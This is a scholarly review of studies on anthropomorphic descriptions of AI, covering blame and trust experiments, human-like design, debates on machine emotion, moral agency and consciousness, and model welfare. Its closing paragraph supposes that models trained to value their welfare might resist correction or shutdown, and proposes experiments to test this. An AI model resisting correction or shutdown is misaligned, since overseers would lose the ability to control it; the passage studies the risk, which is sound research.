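Epstein and colleagues modelled two experiments on the *Edmond de Belamy* affair and ran them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first (127 participants, judging by the reported correlations), people read how humans and an AI system had produced an artwork. Some then read that the work sold at a prestigious auction house, and others that it broke copyright law and incurred a fine. Participants who anthropomorphised the AI more than the median gave it an average responsibility score of 4.75, compared with 3.03 among those below the median.

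That difference might have had other causes, so in the second experiment, with about 320 participants, the researchers varied the description. Some people read about a tool that a human artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted independently. The second group assigned less responsibility to the human artist and more to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. When participants divided $400,000 in proceeds or fines among the humans involved, those who had read about an AI artist again gave a smaller share to the human artist and a larger one to the technologist. Under both descriptions, though, participants held the artist the most accountable of the humans, followed by the curator who chose the work, the technologist, and the crowd whose labour had supplied the algorithm's inputs.

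Watson feared that anthropomorphism would help powerful people escape responsibility. Epstein and colleagues considered whether it might lower the responsibility of every human involved, but found that it shifted responsibility from one person to another. So in a real case, a company that describes its product as an agent might draw more blame to its own engineers.

The experiment shows that descriptions can change moral judgements, but the fourth premise is that the judgements go *wrong*. Showing that requires an independent account of who deserved what, which Epstein and colleagues expressly decline to give. Their example even suggests that the anthropomorphic description could improve a judgement. If Barrat deserved more of the credit for *Edmond de Belamy*, then readers who gave the technologist a larger share came closer to the right judgement, whatever they thought about the AI.

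It is also unclear whether the wording itself changed readers' judgements. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the AI artist both sounded more human and did more. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gives some reason to think that what the AI did matters. Its participants judged cases in which a human instructed an AI to carry out a hack, or an AI instructed a human to do so. In the conditions with an intermediate degree of agency, they assigned more causality and blame to whichever one performed the hack. Readers of the art story may likewise have been responding to what the AI had done, which a plainly worded description could also have conveyed.

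In later experiments, changes in wording have mostly not shifted blame. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about situations involving driver-assistance AI. On a five-point scale, ratings of the AI's blameworthiness averaged 3.50 in the first group and 3.52 in the second, and ratings of its accountability hardly differed either. But the "trustworthy" group agreed more strongly that such AI cares about people's well-being, which may be because their definition included caring about ethical norms. If the label itself caused the belief, however, people took on a false idea of the technology without changing whom they blamed. The third premise would then hold in this case, but the fourth would not.

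Hou and colleagues also asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Anthropomorphic wording did not meaningfully change the rankings. This finding is less secure than their others, because even the articles about catastrophe left the rankings of users and developers largely unchanged. People's views on responsibility may be firm, or the questions may have been poor at detecting a change.

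### Trust

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found no statistically significant difference in people's trust between products described in human terms and products described in plain ones, although the usual fear is that human terms lead people to trust machines too much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, they asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictitious products, one described each way. When the question was which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%).

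In the survey by Inie and colleagues, people favoured human terms for recommendation systems and personal assistants, but in the first of two rounds they favoured plain terms for drones. Biological metaphors such as neurons and synapses brought no overall advantage in either round. Participants' knowledge of computers made no significant difference, which is a small reason to doubt that expertise protects people from the influence of such wording. However, participants had to pick one product from each pair, and some said they had chosen the one they disliked less, so the survey showed which product people preferred but not how much they trusted it.

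In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who watched the companion video credited language models with the most mental capacities, but they trusted the models' output less than people who watched the tool video, averaging 4.31 out of 7 compared with 4.77. This makes sense, since people want a tool to be accurate, while they may like a companion even when it is wrong. In the follow-up, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, and all four groups agreed with it at similar rates, between 74% and 77%.

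The machine video did have one useful effect: when Theta's answer contradicted itself, viewers of that video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. The video explained how language models generate text, so this result modestly supports the kind of research communication that Salles, Evers and Farisco want. It suggests that explaining how the models work may help more than merely avoiding verbs normally used for people.

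### The case for human-like design

Riders did put more trust in the simulated car Iris, but its name and voice were part of its design, not of how people described it. The strongest defence of anthropomorphism in AI also concerns design. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) complain that research on language models concentrates too much on the risks of human-likeness and gives designers little guidance on when it helps. They cite work on more realistic training environments for students, better adherence in virtual medical consultations, and legal tools that non-experts can use.

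Xiao and colleagues sort the cues that make a system seem human into four kinds: perceptual (such as a face), linguistic (such as saying "I"), behavioural (such as planning a trip unprompted) and cognitive (such as appearing to reflect). Designers should strengthen or weaken these cues to suit the user's purpose and the system's competence. For example, a very realistic avatar on a system that can barely hold a conversation will raise expectations that the system can't meet.

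Akbulut and colleagues accept that the effects of human-like AI are often benign, but they describe drawbacks in some of the same settings. Patients may feel ashamed in front of a human-like robot and hold back information it needs. Users who become attached to a chatbot may disclose too much or come to depend on it. Designers also have only partial control over how human-like a language model seems, because it picks up many human-like habits from the human writing it is trained on.

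None of this refutes an argument about researchers' language. A clinic could give its chatbot a warm voice because patients find it easier to use, while the developers describe the system in their papers without mental verbs. The two issues are connected when designers try to match the cues to the system's competence, because they must first know what the system can do. If words such as "understands" or "reasons" have led them to overestimate its abilities, they will make the system seem more capable than it is. Xiao and colleagues say that cognitive cues can suggest deliberation where none exists. Yet they call language models both tools and "social partners", without separating the role people give the models from any capacity the models have for partnership.

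## Peer commentary and whether to measure AI against the human mind

*AJOB Neuroscience* publishes peer commentary, but PubMed's record of *Anthropomorphism in AI* lists none. A few months later, the same three philosophers published a companion paper that did receive a reply. *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* (Farisco, Evers and Salles, 2020) considers when AI should take over work that people now do, particularly the care of patients and children. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published it and the reply, Butkus's *The Human Side of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on 7 July 2020. Butkus doesn't discuss the *AJOB Neuroscience* article but does question whether machines should reason as people do. Salles, Evers and Farisco had already criticised AI researchers in that article for treating the human brain as a privileged model.

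### What organisms have and AI lacks

Farisco and colleagues begin with intelligence in living things. They adopt the brain researcher Gerhard Roth's idea that an organism is intelligent if it can behave flexibly and find new solutions in order to stay alive. Awareness isn't necessary. Single-celled organisms can learn and remember, and some biologists credit them with "minimal intelligence". AI researchers have moved towards a similar idea. Early programs followed fixed instructions for manipulating symbols, but since the 1990s researchers have aimed to build agents that sense their surroundings and adapt to them.

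According to the companion paper, the remaining difference is where the goals come from. An animal looks for food because it needs food, and it knows what matters through its emotions. A warehouse robot may return to its charger when the battery runs low, but only because an engineer decided it should.

This is a sensible distinction, but the paper's definition of emotion doesn't quite support it. For simplicity, Farisco and colleagues describe emotion as the brain's capacity to attach value to things, and values as responses to reward signals that influence choices. Yet they also say that modern AI makes decisions using reward signals. By that definition, a program that has learned to prefer one chess move to another is at least a candidate for emotion. They could reply that an animal's rewards serve its own survival, whereas a programmer chooses the program's. But the animal didn't choose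 its rewards either, since natural selection shaped many of them. They probably mean feeling, because they later write that robots can simulate emotions but not experience them. That is a claim about consciousness, whose relationship to intelligence they had set aside at the start.

Their starting definition of AI is also surprising. They adopt the European Commission's, under which AI systems analyse their environment and act "with some degree of autonomy", and quote a longer version in which the systems perceive, interpret, reason and decide. They had warned about this vocabulary only months earlier. They defend the shorter definition as formal and general, which is reasonable for marking out a field, but they end the paper by saying that AI cannot behave autonomously. Presumably "autonomy" first means operating without constant human control and later means something closer to self-government.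 They never say so, although they should catch this kind of ambiguity with their conceptual approach.

### Unobvious explanations

Farisco and colleagues propose that before AI replaces people in some activity, we should ask which human features are ethically important there and whether the AI has them. An intelligent AI may still lack them. They name two such features, emotional involvement and the ability to draw counterintuitive conclusions, and treat a lack of either as a reason for caution. They do not want to exclude AI from hospitals or nurseries, where it can assist people.

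Farisco and colleagues use crying as an example of a counterintuitive conclusion. Somebody who sees a person cry will usually infer pain, but the person may be overjoyed, and a baby may cry because it has no other way to ask for something. They call reaching such conclusions "abductive" reasoning, though the term normally covers any inference to the explanation that best fits the evidence, however obvious, such as concluding from a wet street that it has rained. They are more interested in the harder skill of noticing when the obvious explanation is wrong. They connect this skill with research showing that the brain is always active and builds models that anticipate experience, instead of only reacting to it.

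In 2020 they wrote that such inference was so far "out of reach for AI". They supported this with a single essay from the magazine *Aeon* about markets, economic planning and tacit knowledge, not with any test of an AI system.

This claim no longer holds in general. If a current language model is asked why someone might be crying, its answers will readily include joy or relief as well as pain.

There is also some evidence on the harder task of recognising which explanation fits. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests, with questions such as what someone in a described situation probably feels or how best to respond. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies. But these tests describe the situation and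 offer a choice of answers, while a robot in a nursery would have to notice for itself that lunch was late and that the child keeps looking at the door. The companion paper's worry about childcare may therefore still apply to a particular robot, but its makers could find out by testing it.

The contrast between a brain that predicts and a machine that reacts has also weakened, because developers train language models to predict text. A brain is still always active, while a model does nothing between requests, but Farisco and colleagues don't show that this difference affects the quality of the inferences.

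### Care without feeling

A model can choose the right answer to a question about grief without feeling grief. In 2020, the companion paper already accepted that AI might recognise and label emotions, but doubted that it could feel with others. Better test scores therefore do not affect the claim about emotion.

The paper gives reasons why a carer's feelings matter even if the care is good. One is that empathy directs a carer's attention to needs that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, a patient may be afraid of a medicine that they know they need and want to take, and the physiological measurements that AI usually monitors won't reveal that fear. Another is that patients and pupils seem to benefit most from staff who show the most empathy. Both reasons concern how empathy helps the person receiving care, so a machine might achieve the same effects in another way. It could ask the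 patient about the medicine. And if the benefit comes from the empathy that carers *show*, a convincing display might be enough. In the study that Placani discusses, health professionals already rated a chatbot's written answers as empathetic far more often than doctors' answers.

Farisco and colleagues' argument about deception is stronger. Makers can build robots that simulate a wide range of emotions, and a child or an elderly person may respond to these as if they were real. Improving the technology doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse, since a better simulation deceives more people. An adult who knows how the robot works can perhaps enjoy the performance, but someone with dementia may be unable to keep in mind that it is a performance. Farisco and colleagues note that nobody had examined the long-term consequences, and add that children looked after by unemotional carers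 might miss certain emotional experiences at a critical age.

Butkus largely agrees about care and asks why anyone would want to reduce human contact in it. Butkus also distinguishes between accepting care from a robot and bonding with it. In surveys that Butkus cites, people in Japan were much more willing than Americans to receive robotic care, but they also indicated that they would feel no pressure to bond with the robot as they would with a person. Some people may find that appealing. A man who is embarrassed to have a nurse wash him, for example, might prefer a machine because it feels nothing about him.

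Pär Segerdahl, summarising the companion paper in a post on the Ethics Blog, describes the missing abilities as ones "needed to satisfy important human needs". This is the most defensible way to read the proposal, because it makes the needs of the patient or child the standard and counts human abilities only so far as they meet those needs. Nobody thinks, for example, that a hoist that lifts patients out of bed should have human qualities.

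### Should machines reason as people do?

Butkus's main objection concerns reasoning. Emotion and unconscious processes run through human thought, so if only dispassionate calculation counted as reasoning, no person would qualify. A machine without emotion could also reach appalling conclusions by valid steps. If it simply maximised total benefit, it might approve experiments on unwilling people, and if it followed an absolute rule against lying, it might tell painful truths without tact.

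Butkus doubts that it is desirable to make machines think more like people. Social life made people sensitive to one another's feelings, but it also taught them to favour their own group, give in to peer pressure and fall into groupthink, suppressing their doubts for the sake of agreement. A nurse who notices that a patient is frightened may also say nothing when a senior doctor makes a mistake. A designer who copies human moral thinking may therefore copy these faults along with the sensitivity.

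This is a good warning, though Butkus doesn't show that the two have to come together. A designer might reproduce a carer's attention to distress and leave out the deference to rank. In practice, designers have less choice than either side assumed in 2020, because language models absorb so much from human writing. Butkus came close to this point in mentioning Microsoft's racist chatbot and an Amazon recruiting tool biased against women, which show that machines can acquire human prejudices without human sympathy.

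Butkus also thinks that a non-human form of moral agency is possible. Farisco and colleagues had granted that AI might in theory develop a moral capacity unlike ours but considered it improbable, and Butkus sees no clear reason why. Machines already find their own ways of optimising, and these could take the form of moral principles, even if people wouldn't recognise them. Butkus admits that such a machine might treat humanity as one more variable. Butkus is also not convinced that artificial moral agents would cause the crisis in how people see themselves that worried Farisco and colleagues, since people have mostly accepted that other animals use tools and have emotional lives. Butkus adds that science fiction has prepared audiences for the idea, but concedes that this is a weak argument.

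Butkus moves too quickly from optimising to morality. A chess program optimises its chances of winning, but winning is not a moral principle for it. Butkus also writes of what an artificial agent "itself chooses" to optimise. The method of the *AJOB Neuroscience* article is useful here. If "chooses" means only that training produced a certain objective, having that objective doesn't make the machine a moral agent. If it means choosing for reasons, as a person does, Butkus has assumed what needed to be shown.

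Even so, the reply exposes a gap in the earlier article. According to Segerdahl, Salles, Evers and Farisco wanted people to pay attention to deep-rooted differences between humans and machines. But if moral agency can take a non-human form, a machine's difference from humans is not in itself evidence that it lacks moral agency. Someone who calls a machine a moral agent might not be anthropomorphising, since they may mean a kind of agency that isn't distinctively human. A critic of anthropomorphism therefore has to explain which differences matter for agency and why.

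### Moral agency and moral status

A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be held responsible. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for their own sake. A newborn has moral status but is not yet a moral agent, and a machine might conceivably be an agent without having any welfare. Farisco and colleagues distinguish moral agency from moral status. They say that an agent must at least be able to choose and behave autonomously, that moral consideration depends on having interests, and that the AI of 2020 seemed to meet neither condition.

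They also doubted that teaching machines right from wrong would make them moral agents, in the sense of being able to give reasons for their decisions. They argued that applying a rule is different from justifying a choice. Language models can now usually give several fluent reasons when asked why they recommended one treatment over another, so many pass a test that only requires stating reasons. A stricter test would require that those reasons led to the decision, and an investigator would have to look at how the model reached its answer. People often fail the stricter test too, for example when they invent a respectable reason after deciding on impulse.

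People's perceptions can't replace such an investigation. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a theory that people attribute moral qualities to an AI system to the extent that they think it has a mind. Emotional expressions, personal-sounding opinions and displays of confidence can encourage them to see the system as human-like. A company could add or remove all of these without changing how the system arrives at its moral advice.

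Farisco and colleagues also conclude that, because AI lacks interests, preferences and autonomy, certain claims about the threats it poses seem exaggerated or at least premature. This doesn't follow, because a machine can be dangerous without having interests. A program that controls a power grid could cause a disaster by pursuing a badly chosen target, whether or not it is a moral agent. The lack of these features is relevant, though, to whether the program should be blamed afterwards.

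### Consciousness in other forms

Two of the three philosophers later said more explicitly that human consciousness may not be the only kind. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), Farisco, Evers and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux use the evolution of the human brain as their reference. They identify features of the brain that seem important for human-like experience, and they think AI is limited in its ability to reproduce that experience. But they say that nobody can rule out partial or alternative forms of consciousness in AI, different in kind from ours. Because the word "consciousness" would then cover different things, they ask researchers to specify which level or type they are trying to build and how it would resemble or differ from the human type.

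Evers and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, break the concept of consciousness down further, into several components and dimensions that researchers can study separately. They use awareness as their worked example. A system might have some of these components and dimensions and lack others, so "Is it conscious?" may have no single answer.

This brings Farisco and Evers closer to Butkus, who had made a similar suggestion about moral agency. It is also in slight tension with the 2020 complaint about privileging the brain. They can reasonably reply that humans are the one case of consciousness that everybody accepts. But a checklist drawn from human brains may miss a form of consciousness that works differently. Dividing consciousness into dimensions doesn't entirely solve this, since researchers still need a source for the dimensions.

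Salles and Farisco proposed closer cooperation between neuroethics and AI ethics, which different research communities usually pursue. *BMC Neuroscience*, which published their proposal, has also invited papers for a collection called *Neuroethics and AI*, with artificial consciousness among its topics. Neuroethicists have relevant experience. Evers and Farisco had earlier worked with the neurologist Steven Laureys on disorders of consciousness, in which a patient may be aware but unable to show it. Language models present nearly the reverse difficulty, because they learned to describe feelings fluently from the writing of people who had them. Their descriptions are therefore poor evidence for or against their having feelings.

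### Two opposite errors

*Anthropomorphism in AI* is mainly about the error of crediting a machine with a mind it lacks. The opposite error, denying that a machine has a mind when it does, resembles what Frans de Waal called anthropodenial in the study of animals. Advice to emphasise the differences between people and machines protects against the first error but could encourage the second, at least if readers take every difference as a reason to dismiss the possibility that a machine has a mind.

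Both errors are possible in the dispute over model welfare, which is about whether developers should protect AI models in case the models have interests. The AI company Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. A developer could forbid cruelty towards its models but still let users lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research.

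The developer could justify the rule without refuting Suleyman, as long as the chance of suffering isn't negligible and the rule would burden users little, since very few people have a legitimate use for prolonged cruelty to a chatbot. An expensive measure, such as keeping every old model running indefinitely, would need much better evidence that the models have interests. A developer can forbid cruelty because AI might have something important and still accept Farisco and colleagues' advice to be cautious about replacing carers, which they gave because AI might lack something important.

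A rule against cruelty to an AI could mislead users in a way that Salles, Evers and Farisco would recognise, because cruelty normally requires a victim who can suffer. If the rule does not mention that the developer is uncertain whether the AI can suffer, users may conclude that the developer has found evidence that it can. The rule could instead prohibit sustained abusive messages, although "abusive" has some of the same implications.

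Another possible objection to protecting model welfare is that models that learn in training that their welfare matters might resist correction. This could be true even if models are conscious, so it isn't evidence that they are not. The objection also applies more to how models are trained than to a rule for users. A company could forbid users from treating models cruelly without training the models to insist on their own welfare, though later models' training data may well mention the rule. Developers could test whether that makes models harder to control by training otherwise similar models with and without such material and comparing how readily they accept correction or shutdown.
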